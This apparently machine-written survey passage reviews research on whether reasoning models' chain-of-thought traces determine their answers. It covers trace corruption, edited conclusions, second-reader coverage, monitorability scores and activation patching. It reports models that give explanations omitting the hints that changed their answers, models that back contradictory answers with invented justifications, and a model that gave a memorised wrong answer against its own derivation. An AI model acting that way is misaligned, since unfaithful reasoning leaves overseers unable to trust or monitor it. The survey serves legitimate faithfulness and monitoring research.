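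The BIG-Bench Hard figure is probably too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that the model had followed the error in 24% of cases, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The figures differed because the scoring had marked some correct answers as wrong. The order of the three datasets stayed the same under human annotation, with 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K.

Jia and Mu also tried to separate surviving answers where the model silently repaired the corrupted reasoning from those where it openly corrected it, using another language model as judge. The share labelled as silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four wordings of the judge's instructions, so a rate of silent repair from a single judge and a single prompt means little.

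Even a reliable rate wouldn't show how much work happens after the reasoning ends. A model that reads "17 × 24 = 418" and then writes "408 − 13 = 395" has silently bypassed the error, but it did so within its written reasoning. The model also seems able to work the answer out again from the question, although Jia and Mu argue that making it continue, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, prevents this. In the 94.5% of GSM8K continuations they label as silent bypass, the model must have got the right numbers from somewhere, and the question is the obvious source.

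The R1 distill, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, needs separate treatment because Jia and Mu corrupted steps in the explanation it writes after its end-of-thinking marker. They attribute its low error rates to a trained habit of self-checking. If the intact reasoning trace was still in the context, a simpler explanation is that the model could have taken the right answer from it.

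### Early errors and late errors

Jia and Mu found that early errors had the largest effect. The share of Gemma's continuations that followed the error fell from 33.5% when it came a quarter of the way through the chain to 27.4% at the middle and 22.5% at three quarters. This is partly because an early error has more steps left to spread through. The share of errors that led to a wrong answer was 19.7% with one or two steps left and 41.0% with nine or more.

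Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found nearly the opposite in February 2026. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and read off the model's preference among answers immediately. Their measure starts from a margin $m$, the amount by which the raw score of the correct answer's first token exceeds that of the best wrong token:

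$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

If the complete, clean chain gives a margin of 8 and the corrupted one a margin of 2, the score is 75. The score exceeds 100 if a wrong answer takes the lead, and it is negative if the corruption increases the correct answer's margin. Ye and colleagues first divide both margins by a constant for each model to make models comparable, but the constant cancels out of the ratio.

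The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 100 examples from each of three tasks. On GSM8K, the average score was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, the scores were 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5, in the same order. Gemma got 99% of those puzzles right, but its margin grew when they corrupted its reasoning.

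According to Ye and colleagues, a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain and then drops. In their results for individual models and tasks, the peak varies more widely, from step 5 of 8 to the last of 16 steps.

The two studies can both be right. An early error has more chances to spread if the model keeps writing. But if the model must answer immediately, an error near the end may be its most recent result, with no later step to correct it.

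Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the model ignored the corrupted step or that the steps before it were already enough. High scores are ambiguous too, because the corrupted chain also lacks the clean chain's later steps. Even Gemma's negative score may partly reflect a shorter chain. Cutting the clean chain at the same point would isolate the effect of the error.

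### Removing the ending or falsifying it

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared truncation and corruption directly. They used 250 GSM8K problems in 11 languages and had each model reason in the language of the question. Then they either removed the last third of the trace or changed a number in its last sentence. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the models lost.

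| Model | English, last third removed | English, wrong number | French, last third removed | French, wrong number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distill, 7B | 43 | 74 | 32 | 54 |
| R1 distill, 32B | 26 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 17 | 64 | 14 |

The R1 distills usually lost more from a wrong number than from a missing ending, although the 32B model in English was an exception. They often gave the false number as their answer. The 32B distill did so 12% of the time in English, 46% in French and 60% in Swahili.

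Zhao and colleagues suggest that the distilled models may keep reasoning internally after the visible text breaks off. But the first two thirds of a trace often already contain the answer, so the models may only be copying it.

Qwen3 shows the reverse pattern. This may be because its traces repeat the answer several times in the last third, so that changing one number leaves other copies intact. Zhao and colleagues suspect instead that the model had seen the problems in training. That is less likely, because a model that had memorised the answers should still answer correctly when the ending is missing, and Qwen3-14B lost 75 points in English.

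### Errors repaired after the trace ends

Most of these experiments don't show whether the model recovered before or after its reasoning ended. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, measured the two separately. They had GPT-5 write the start of a reasoning trace with an arithmetic mistake in it, such as 3 + 4 = 6. The model being tested then continued the trace, closed it and answered. In one example, the model reached $20 in the trace but then gave the correct answer, $18.

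On GSM8K, three R1 distills with 8 to 32 billion parameters gave the right answer after a wrong trace in 55–78% of cases and corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6%. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the first figure fell to 41–59%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error more often within the trace (42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on the harder set) than after it (20.1% and 10.8%).

Without an injected error, no model gave a right answer after a wrong trace on more than 1.9% of questions. Phan and colleagues call this a recovery rate, but most questions had a correct trace, so there was no error to recover from. Among wrong traces alone, the 8B distill recovered in about 11% of cases on GSM8K, and the rates for the other models and problem sets were between zero and 9%.

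That is still far below the rate for injected errors, probably because the model would never have made most of those errors itself. A model that can add 3 and 4 can correct a wrong sum inserted into its reasoning. Its own errors more often involve something it can't do, and it still can't do it when it writes the answer. Results from injected errors therefore show what a model can repair, but overstate how often it repairs errors in normal use.

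*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) also distinguishes injected errors from a model's own. In its experiments, the model always wrote that there was an error before correcting it. So not all models that correct themselves do so silently.

Phan and colleagues attribute the recoveries to an internal mechanism that detects errors. They wrote new problems of the same type and the recoveries persisted, which ruled out memorised answers. The recoveries also persisted when they hid the question or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Hiding the question doesn't fully rule out that the model solved the problem again, because a trace usually restates the numbers needed to solve it.

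The repair may also be less hidden than the name "hidden self-correction" suggests. Phan and colleagues describe the ordinary answer stage as a summary of the reasoning, so these models write some text before their final answer, and that text could contain the correct sum.

Detecting an error is also different from repairing it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that, in five models, a simple classifier applied to their internal activations detected injected errors almost perfectly, but its output did not predict whether the error would reach the final answer.

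### Traces from other questions

The most drastic corruption replaces the whole trace. Sullivan and Koller used it as a check in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (October 2026), which studies how training changes the language of a model's reasoning. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, either by rewarding correct final answers or by having the models imitate written solutions. Each trained model then wrote traces and answers for 128 questions.

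Sullivan and Koller sorted the traces into ten groups by length. For each question $x$, with the model's own trace $z$ and answer $y$, they swapped in five traces $z_k$ that the model had written for other questions in the same length group. The average gap in probability for one question is

$$\Delta = p(y \mid x, z) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p(y \mid x, z_k)$$

The mean gap was positive for every trained model, but it ranged from about 0.05 for one version of Gemma to 0.92 for one version of Qwen. Sullivan and Koller conclude that the models were not performing "invisible reasoning", in which a trace provides room for unseen computation and its words don't matter.

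A large gap shows that the length of the trace can't fully explain the answers, because another trace of the same length would then work just as well. It also rules out a model that gets the answer from the question alone and ignores the trace's contents. A gap of 0.05 rules out much less, even if it is statistically significant.

The gap does not show what the model takes from its own trace. The sample traces that Sullivan and Koller print usually end by stating their result, so a swapped trace supplies a wrong answer as well as irrelevant steps. Suppose the pens question comes with a trace about 12 crates of 31 apples, with 9 rotten apples in total, which ends "372 − 9 = 363". If the model answers 363, the probability of 395 falls to almost nothing, even if the model could have worked out 395 without a trace. In that case, the gap measures how readily the model copies the answer stated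 in the trace it is given.

A large gap also doesn't show how much computation remained after the original trace. A trace with only the plan for the pens problem could produce a large gap if the model needed the plan and did both calculations after it. It would help to delete the stated result from both traces and record how often the model answers with the swapped trace's result.

### A corruption that tells the explanations apart

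When a model gives the same answer after its reasoning is corrupted, it may have got the answer directly from the question, copied it from a clean step, corrected the error without comment, or worked the answer out again at the answer position. These explanations can overlap, since the model may correct the error silently at the answer position. To separate them, an experimenter can choose errors so that each source of information leads to a different number.

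One way to corrupt the reasoning in the pens problem is to keep the plan in step 1, change step 2 to "17 × 26 = 452", delete steps 3 and 4, close the trace and force an immediate answer. The new step has 26 where the question has 24, and its product is also wrong, because 17 × 26 is 442.

| Forced answer | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| 452 | Copied the last number and did not subtract |
| 439 | Accepted 452 and subtracted 13 at the answer position |
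| 429 | Redid 17 × 26 correctly, then subtracted 13 |
| 395 | Used the 24 from the question |

None of the numbers 439, 429 and 395 appears in the text, so the model can't have copied them. An answer of 429 would mean that the model had used the trace's figures to correct the arithmetic without saying so.

An answer of 395 takes further runs to explain. If the model gives 395 just as often with an empty trace, it could get the answer from the question alone. If 395 becomes common only after the corrupted step, that step helped even though it was wrong, perhaps because the model restored the misquoted 24. Replacing step 2 with filler tokens of the same length would test whether the extra forward passes were enough. With the question removed, the model should stop answering 395, since the corrupted trace never mentions 24.

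Restoring the original steps 3 and 4 after the corrupted step measures copying. Any rise in the share of answers that are 395 comes from the restored text, which contains both 408 and 395. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes an edit that replaces every occurrence of the right answer with the same wrong number. The paper uses this edit to test automatic judges of reasoning, but it would work equally well here for removing the copies of 395 while leaving 408 in place.

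Finally, the experimenter can let the model write an explanation before it answers. If 395 is rare when the model must answer immediately but common when it can write first, the repair depends on the written text, and a person reading the whole output can probably find it. The same comparison on Phan and colleagues' problems would show how much of their hidden self-correction happens outside the written text.

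These tests need many problems with different numbers, chosen so that each way of computing the answer gives a different result, and errors small enough that the trace doesn't look corrupted. Even then, an answer of 439 shows only that the model will use a product it finds in the trace. With the original trace, the model may have also computed 408 internally, and the written figure may have made no difference to its answer.

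## Keeping the reasoning fixed and changing what comes after it

Corrupting a trace shows what a model does with reasoning it would not have written. An experimenter can instead keep a trace fixed and change what follows the closing marker. If the answer changes, something after the trace helped determine it.

### Three ways to finish the same trace

With the pens trace that stops at the plan, the experimenter can make the model answer immediately, let it write an explanation before it answers, or give the question and the trace to a different model to answer.

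Comparing the model's immediate answer with its explained one isolates the effect of the explanation written in the answer. If the model answers 398 immediately but 395 after writing out both calculations, it used the explanation to do computation it hadn't completed in the trace. If it answers 395 both times, it didn't need the explanation, but the trace may still have been incomplete, because the model could have done both calculations at the answer position without writing them out.

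Giving the trace to a second reader tests coverage, which is how fully the trace contains what another reader needs to reach the model's answer. The result means little unless the experimenter also knows how often that reader gives the same answer without the trace.

Answers can also differ by chance. If the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, two explained answers after the same trace may disagree, and the experimenter has to measure how often they do. Always picking the most likely token avoids this problem.

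### Traces with an edited conclusion

In May 2025, Xiong and colleagues compared immediate and explained answers from six open-weight models, with each model always picking the most likely token. Four were R1 distills with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The other two, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Skywork's OR1-32B-Preview, had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when a check confirms its final answer. Skywork trained OR1 from the 32B R1 distill, so comparing those two models gives some idea of what the extra training changed.

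The questions were the 198 in GPQA-Diamond and 88 from the "global facts" part of MMLU, which mostly test recall. R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote the traces for the main results, and the researchers edited the ending of each trace to favour a wrong option. A bare edit began "But after considering all this, I think" and named the wrong option without giving a reason. For an argued edit, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short, plausible line of reasoning that led to the wrong option.

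With $T'$ for the edited trace, the two measures are

$$\text{draft reliance} = \mathbb{1}\big[M(x,T',G) = M(x,T',\varnothing)\big]$$

$$\text{draft-answer consistency} = \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{ANS}(M(x,T')) = \mathrm{ANS}(T')\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the model writes no explanation, ANS extracts the stated answer from a text, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the equation holds and 0 if it doesn't. Say the edited trace ends with option C. A model that answers A both with and without an explanation scores 1 for reliance and 0 for consistency.

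The table gives average scores in percent over both kinds of edit. The consistency scores also average over immediate and explained answers.

| Model | Reliance, GPQA | Consistency, GPQA | Reliance, MMLU | Consistency, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distill, 7B | 48.7 | 39.7 | 80.3 | 78.3 |
| R1 distill, 8B | 68.2 | 43.5 | 78.4 | 57.3 |
| R1 distill, 14B | 71.2 | 46.4 | 93.1 | 64.6 |
| R1 distill, 32B | 67.1 | 40.8 | 94.5 | 81.8 |
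| QwQ | 83.8 | 19.5 | 85.6 | 13.4 |
| OR1 | 66.8 | 29.9 | 78.1 | 49.6 |

On GPQA, suppressing the explanation changed about 30% of the answers for four of the models, half for the 7B distill and 16% for QwQ. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the answer stage does new reasoning instead of just summarizing the trace. The MMLU scores are less informative for the two largest distills because they wrote an average of only 14 and 21 tokens after the trace, which left almost no explanation to suppress.

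Explaining first also made most models less likely to accept the edited conclusion. After a bare edit on GPQA, the 7B distill gave the edited option 77% of the time when it answered immediately and 23% when it explained first. For the 32B distill, the figures were 40% and 17%. Explaining lets a model recheck the evidence and drop an unsupported conclusion.

One MMLU question asks for a percentage of people from Tunisia as of 2018, with the options 24%, 39%, 54% and 69%. The edited trace ended with B, 39%. When QwQ had to answer immediately, it gave B and then wrote a step-by-step justification in which it called the other options inconsistent with the reported data. When it could explain first, it cited a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, wrote that 39% or higher was inconsistent with the data for Tunisia, and answered A. The explanation changed the answer, so the model fails on reliance,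 and the explained answer also fails on consistency.

QwQ backed two incompatible answers with the same kind of appeal to data, so its explanations are poor evidence of where either answer came from. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found similarly unreliable explanations on a larger scale. The experimenters inserted hints into the traces of three reasoning models, and across 45,000 samples the hints reliably changed the answers. When they asked the models to explain the changed answers, the models left out the inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with the most extreme hints.

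### High reliance with low consistency

Xiong and colleagues interpret a reliance score of 1 as meaning that the trace alone determines the answer. QwQ's results on GPQA don't fit that interpretation. After bare edits, it gave the same answer with and without an explanation 87% of the time, but its immediate answer matched the edited conclusion only 12% of the time. So on at least three quarters of the questions, it gave the same answer both times, and that answer differed from the edited conclusion.

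The measure tests whether the explanation changes the answer, so a high score doesn't establish what else determined the answer. The answer could have come from the question or from reasoning earlier in the trace. A model that ignored its trace and answered every question from memory would score 100% for reliance.

Low consistency is ambiguous for a different reason. Suppose we add a last line favouring 382 to the four-step pens trace, which works out 395 and checks it. A model that then answers 395 disagrees with the last line but agrees with all the working above it. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from a trace can improve accuracy when its intermediate conclusions are correct but its final one is wrong. They still count the departure as unfaithful because they are measuring behaviour, not correctness. But 395 is the better result for someone who wants to know whether the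 trace's reasoning determined the answer.

The larger models seem to be influenced by the reasons they are given. On GPQA, when it could explain first, the 32B distill accepted 17% of edits made without an argument and 43% of edits made with one, while the 7B distill accepted 23% and 20%. A model that had stopped using its trace would accept both kinds of edit at the same rate.

OR1's consistency is 10.9 percentage points lower than the 32B distill's on GPQA and 32.1 points lower on MMLU. Xiong and colleagues suggest that RLVR strengthens unseen computation in the answer stage and makes the model less sensitive to its trace. Their detailed results rule out one alternative, that OR1 abandons the edited conclusion while writing its explanation. On MMLU, the gap is about 32 points whether or not the model explains first, and on GPQA it is larger without an explanation (13 points) than with one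 (9 points). Another possibility is that OR1 has learned to give more weight to the working above the edit, and these results can't distinguish that from answering without the trace.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) took reference solutions to GSM8K problems and combined correct or corrupted working with a correct or wrong answer line. When the working was correct but the answer line was wrong, Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong answer from that line 56% of the time and Qwen3-8B 65%. When the working was corrupted too, the rates were 95% and 92%.

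Garcia concludes that the answer line matters far more than the working, because both models got at least 95% right when only the working was corrupted. But when the answer line was wrong, correct working still raised accuracy from 2% to 40% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 5% to 35% for Qwen3-8B.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, adopted the wrong answer line on only 1 of 100 problems and answered 94% correctly. It got 30% right from the question alone, so on most problems it must have used the working above the false line. QwQ comes from the same base model, and its low consistency may well have the same cause. However, Garcia's problems are much easier than GPQA, and Xiong and colleagues did not publish a question-only score, which would show whether the cause is the same.

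A model might also reject an edited conclusion because the edit looks suspicious. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that recent reasoning models detect changes to their own traces with only very modest accuracy, and do about as well with other models' traces. That makes suspicion a less likely explanation for most of QwQ's rejections, but a model could react to an odd sentence without being able to identify it as an edit when asked.

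Xiong and colleagues report reliance only for edited traces. These traces contradict themselves, so even a small influence may be enough to change the model's answer. The 30% figure therefore probably overstates how often explanations change answers in normal use. On unedited traces from GSM8K and a harder set of mathematics problems, Phan and colleagues found that four models gave a wrong answer after a correct trace on at most 0.7% of questions. Those questions are easier than GPQA, so the rate on GPQA could be a good deal higher.

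Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, compared these two measures with a separate test of monitorability, using Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distill saved at successive points in training. In that test, a monitor had to tell from the trace whether a hint in the question had influenced the model. The score was the share of influenced cases the monitor caught multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly cleared, so 80% and 90% would give 0.72.

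This score and the trace-editing scores rose and fell together on most tasks for Qwen3-4B. For the smaller model, they did so on competition mathematics but much less consistently on other tasks. This agreement is encouraging because one test changes the question and the other changes the end of the trace. However, monitorability tended to be higher when the model's answer tokens attended more to the question and less to the trace. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju warn of a "false sense of monitorability", in which the trace looks faithful but rationalizes an answer that came mostly from the question.

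### Giving the trace to a second reader

Neither reliance nor consistency measures how complete a trace is. For that, the experimenter needs a reader $R$, which sees the question $x$ and the trace $T$ and tries to arrive at the original model's answer $y$. The trace's contribution is

$$C = \Pr[R(x,T)=y] - \Pr[R(x,\varnothing)=y]$$

If the reader gives the original model's answer 90% of the time with the trace and 60% without it, the trace adds 30 percentage points, or three quarters of the 40 it could have added. The 90% figure alone would overstate the trace's contribution, because it includes the cases where the reader would have given the same answer without the trace.

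*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade reasoning traces instead of answering from them. Each trace gets one score from 0 to 4 for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow the text, and another for coverage. A trace gets a 4 for coverage if the person who asked the question could reach the same output from it without further non-trivial reasoning. If the question asks for the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4, a trace with all the arithmetic but no mention of Pythagoras' theorem gets a 3, and a trace with only the last calculation, the square root of 25, gets a 2.

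Emmons and colleagues graded traces from five models on difficult questions that the model had answered correctly. Average coverage, as a percentage of full marks, ranged from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An average of 95.3% could mean that about 5% of the traces got no marks or that about 19% lost one mark each. Some of R1's traces lacked most of the required calculations, and some of gpt-oss-120b's contained no mention of the solution that the model then gave.

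Whether a step is non-trivial depends on the reader. The plan for the pens problem leaves out 17 × 24, which an adult with a pencil might consider trivial but a child would not. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's abilities implicitly set the standard. A very capable grader may therefore treat as trivial the same steps that the original model did without writing them down.

Having the reader answer avoids some of this guesswork. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave traces from three stronger models, including gpt-oss-20b, to four weaker models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They cut each trace into ten parts and revealed one more part at a time. At every stage, each reader either answered immediately or reasoned further first.

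Given the complete trace, the readers came within 0.2 percentage points of the stronger models' accuracy on AIME problems, averaged over all the pairs. Reasoning by themselves, they had scored 16–46%, against 70–84% for the stronger models. This doesn't establish excellent coverage, because a reader that only has to find the answer in the text doesn't need the rest of the trace.

Cheng and colleagues checked for this by recording when the correct answer first appeared in each trace. They looked at cases where the stronger model was right and the reader was also right at some stage. The table shows how often the reader's first correct answer came before the complete answer had appeared in the trace.

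| Task | Reader answers immediately | Reader may reason first |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 5.5% | 88.1% |
| ZebraLogic | 40.1% | 77.1% |

On AIME, readers that had to answer immediately were almost always copying the answer from the trace. The search looked for the correct number anywhere in the trace, so small numbers that appeared by coincidence before the model had worked out the answer could have made copying look somewhat more common than it was. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles whose answers have many parts, immediate readers had seen an average of 83% of those parts by the time they first got the whole answer right.

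On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 64.4% of the immediate readers' first correct answers came before the trace contained the answer. The readers already differed in accuracy before seeing any of the trace, and their ranking stayed roughly the same as they saw more of it. Much of their success evidently came from their own knowledge, so the score without a trace has to be subtracted.

If the reader can reason before answering, the experiment measures how useful an unfinished trace is as a starting point. Cheng and colleagues had a language model classify how 494 AIME prefixes had helped a reader that could not solve the problems without the trace. About half supplied an approach, such as a useful way of splitting up the problem, and about half supplied partial results. So a trace can help another model a great deal while leaving it most of the work. An experiment to measure how much the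 original trace left undone should have the reader answer immediately, preferably from a trace with the stated answer removed.

The score also depends on which model reads the trace. *CoT-X* (2025) passed traces among eight R1 and Qwen3 models and found that traces helped more within a model family than across families. R1 traces also helped Qwen3 models more than Qwen3 traces helped R1 models. A low score with a single reader may therefore reflect a mismatch in style rather than a gap in the reasoning.

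A net gain can also hide losses. If a trace corrects 35% of a reader's answers and makes another 5% wrong, the net gain is 30 points. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) reports the two changes separately, which shows how often a trace causes a reader to miss a question it would otherwise have got right.

An experimenter could connect this test to the answer stage by also giving the reader the original model's explanation, with the final answer removed from both the trace and the explanation. In the pens example, a small reader might fail with the plan alone but succeed once it also has "17 × 24 = 408". The gain from adding the explanation would measure how much of the reader's missing work the model wrote after its trace ended.

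### Answers that contradict a finished trace

A trace can have full coverage and still end with a different answer from the one the model gives. Emmons and colleagues' instructions to the grader include a sample case in which the trace correctly derives a hypotenuse of 5, then rejects it because of an invented "Newton's law of triangles" and ends with 2.92. The model answers 5, and the trace gets full marks because it contains all the reasoning needed for that answer.

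Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes argued for one solution in its real traces and then gave a completely different one without justification. Emmons and colleagues do not count these cases. Because they graded only correct answers, they would have missed any case where the model reached the right solution in its reasoning and then gave a wrong one.

Contradictions are easier to study after an injected error, as in Phan and colleagues' example, where the trace ended with $20 and the model then answered $18. In the sample responses they print for variants of that example, the model writes the correct sum, 3 + 4 = 7, after its trace, so the "hidden self-correction" is visible to anyone who reads past the closing marker.

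Changing the first few words of the answer stage made such contradictions less common. When Phan and colleagues started the answer with "Based on my thinking above", the share of GSM8K problems with a wrong trace and a right answer fell from 55% to 32% for the 8B distill and from 74% to 63% for the 32B distill.

In another variant, Phan and colleagues closed the trace right after the injected error. Qwen3-4B then answered 81% of the GSM8K problems correctly. When it could continue the trace, 20% of the problems had a wrong trace and a right answer. Phan and colleagues interpret the difference as stronger self-correction. A simpler explanation is that the model had often fixed the error within the trace, and now had to solve nearly the whole problem in the answer stage instead.

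Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a different kind of contradiction. During training, the model sometimes went back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 cm² but kept writing 48. Its trace ended with a statement that it would type 48. In the answer stage, it derived 24 again but gave 48 as its final answer.

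The training data had the wrong answer, 48, for this problem, so the model had been rewarded for giving it. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals suggests that the model had memorized 48 and that the number was already active while the model was reading the question. Anthropic often saw this behaviour on problems with wrong answers in the training data, but did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use.

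Draft-answer consistency would count this example as a success, because the trace's last statement and the final answer are both 48. Coverage would be high for 24 and close to zero for 48, since no valid step leads to 48. The explanation didn't help either, even though it gave the correct result directly before the final answer.

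## Looking inside the model at the point where it answers

All the tests so far change the text and compare the answers. If a model answers 395 after a trace that stops at 408, these tests show that the model can do the subtraction, but not where in the network the subtraction happens. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the vectors that the network computes at each layer and position, called activations, and change them during a run.

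### Attention, probes and patching

Each attention step has several heads that run in parallel, and each head divides a fixed amount of weight among the current position and the earlier ones. Attention analysis adds up the weight the answer tokens give to the question, the trace and the answer so far. This shows where a head collects information, but not whether that information affects the output.

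A probe is a small classifier that reads information from activations. To check whether a model has already computed the answer 395 when its trace ends, a researcher could collect activations at the closing marker for thousands of similar problems, train a probe to predict the answers, and test it on new problems. If the probe does better than guessing, the activations contain information about the answer, though the model may not use it.

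Activation patching tests whether the model uses the information in an activation. Suppose one reasoning trace ends with "408, then take away 13" and another with "408, then take away 15", so the answers are 395 and 393. The researcher runs the second problem but replaces its activation at one layer and position with the one from the first run. If the answer changes to 395, something in that activation affected it. Patching the position of the final number should change the answer in early layers, but not after information about the number has reached the answer position. From about that layer on, patching the answer position should change the answer instead.

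A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that a given city is in. If the city is Lyon, the model has to work out that the country is France, but it never writes "France". At one token after the city's name, a probe identified the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 onward, yet replacing the entire activation there did not change the answer.

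Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a similar gap in additions by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Probes could read the carries (such as the 1 carried from 7 + 5 = 12), but swapping them between problems rarely changed the answer as expected. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap produced the expected answer in 8 of 64 test pairs, and direct patching produced it in none. The model may still use carries but store them across many positions or in a form these methods miss.

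A failed probe is also weak evidence that information is absent. At the last token of the prompt, Merin's ordinary probes correctly read a digit copied from the question only 12–27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit raised accuracy to at least 79% on average, so information about the digit was present at that token.

A successful patch doesn't always show where the model computed its answer. The full activation just before a word has to contain whatever the remaining layers need to produce that word, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. Replacing that activation in a late layer will therefore usually change the word, wherever the model computed it. The positions where patching fails are often more informative.

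### Answers read off the trace

In September 2025, Zhang and colleagues used attention analysis and patching to study three R1 distills with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The answer tokens attended substantially to the reasoning trace, but more to the answer written so far. They attended fairly little to the question and hardly at all to the markers around the trace.

Totals like these can mislead, because some heads in early layers spread their attention almost evenly, which gives a long trace a lot of weight just because of its length. In certain heads in the middle layers (8–16 in the Llama-based model and 14–22 in the 7B Qwen-based one), attention instead moved along the trace from the beginning as the model wrote its answer. It often stopped near a "wait" or "alternatively", where the trace turned from solving the problem to checking it. We would expect this if the model was writing up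 a solution it already had.

Even these heads don't show conclusively what the model used. In one trace, the 1.5B model wrote that the constant term of an expression was 0, when it was −24. One such head gave a lot of weight to an earlier remark that a different term was 0, which probably explains the mistake, but it also gave weight to the −24.

For the patching experiment, Zhang and colleagues needed pairs of slightly different questions with different answers, such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" and the same question about a hexagon. OpenAI's o1 generated 200 pairs. After they removed pairs with answers longer than one token or with overly long responses, 59 pairs remained for the 8B model, 67 for the 7B and 22 for the 1.5B.

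Each model wrote a trace and an answer for both questions. Zhang and colleagues gave the two traces matching closing phrases, padded them to equal length, and patched activations from the first run into the second, one token and layer at a time. If LD is the raw score of the first answer minus that of the second, the effect of a patch is

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

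where "clean" is the first run and "corrupted" the second. A value of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it restored the first run's full preference. In the example they show in detail, patching the token that differed between the closing phrases raised the value to about 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues call this highly effective in flipping the answer, but they report the size of the shift and not how often the answer flips. A patch effect of 0.5 may or may not flip it. For example, if LD is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted one, an effect of 0.5 leaves the two answers tied.

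The effect of patching the trace faded in the later layers, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the answer began to have an effect. So the information seems to move from the trace to the answer position in the middle layers, roughly where the trace-following heads are.

However, the patched token was the conclusion stated in the trace. The experiment shows that these models can copy a conclusion from the trace. The effect was stronger when the trace used the same answer-box format as the answer, which makes copying easier. The experiment doesn't test what the models do when the trace stops before a conclusion.

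In another experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced the trace with a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. The three models still solved 78–87% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 94–96% with a trace. These figures cover only problems with complete, correctly formatted responses. The prompt still told the models to reason step by step, so they could do much of the missing reasoning in the written answer.

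Activations in the trace may also contain more information than its words do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a test that saves the activation at one token of a trace and patches it in just before the model answers the same question without reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that such patches produced the correct answer most often when they came from the first quarter of the trace, and less often with each later quarter. However, some patched models wrote out a full solution before answering, so an early activation might supply a method for solving the problem rather than the answer itself.

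### A last step at the answer position

The clearest case of a model finishing its work at the answer comes from very small models that reason without text. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained three-layer transformers on chains of arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 50 counts. With inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, the steps are

$$s_1 = x_1,\qquad s_2 = s_1x_2 + 1,\qquad s_3 = s_2x_3 + 1 \pmod{50}$$

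For inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result $s_2$ is 13. The last step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, so the answer is 16.

Liang and Pan used a training method called CODI, in which the same network learns both to write out every step and to replace those steps with a fixed number of internal vectors, here six. An answer marker follows these latent steps, and then the model answers. To find where each part of the computation happens, they changed one input, which made the answer wrong, and then patched in activations from the original run.

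| Changed input | Where they patched | Correct answers restored |
|---|---|---|
| Last ($x_3$) | Any of the six latent steps | 0% |
| Last ($x_3$) | Answer marker, after the second layer | 100% |
| Middle ($x_2$) | Marker before the latent steps, after the second layer | 100% |
| Middle ($x_2$) | First latent step | about 80% |
| Middle ($x_2$) | Second latent step, earlier layers | about 70% |
| Middle ($x_2$) | Later latent steps | 0% |

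The 100% at the answer marker is expected, since only one layer remained after the patch. The 0% for the latent steps is more informative. Changing the last input from 5 to 6 leaves $s_2$ at 13, and the latent steps apparently hold $s_2$ but nothing about the last input, so the model can't have computed the answer in those steps.

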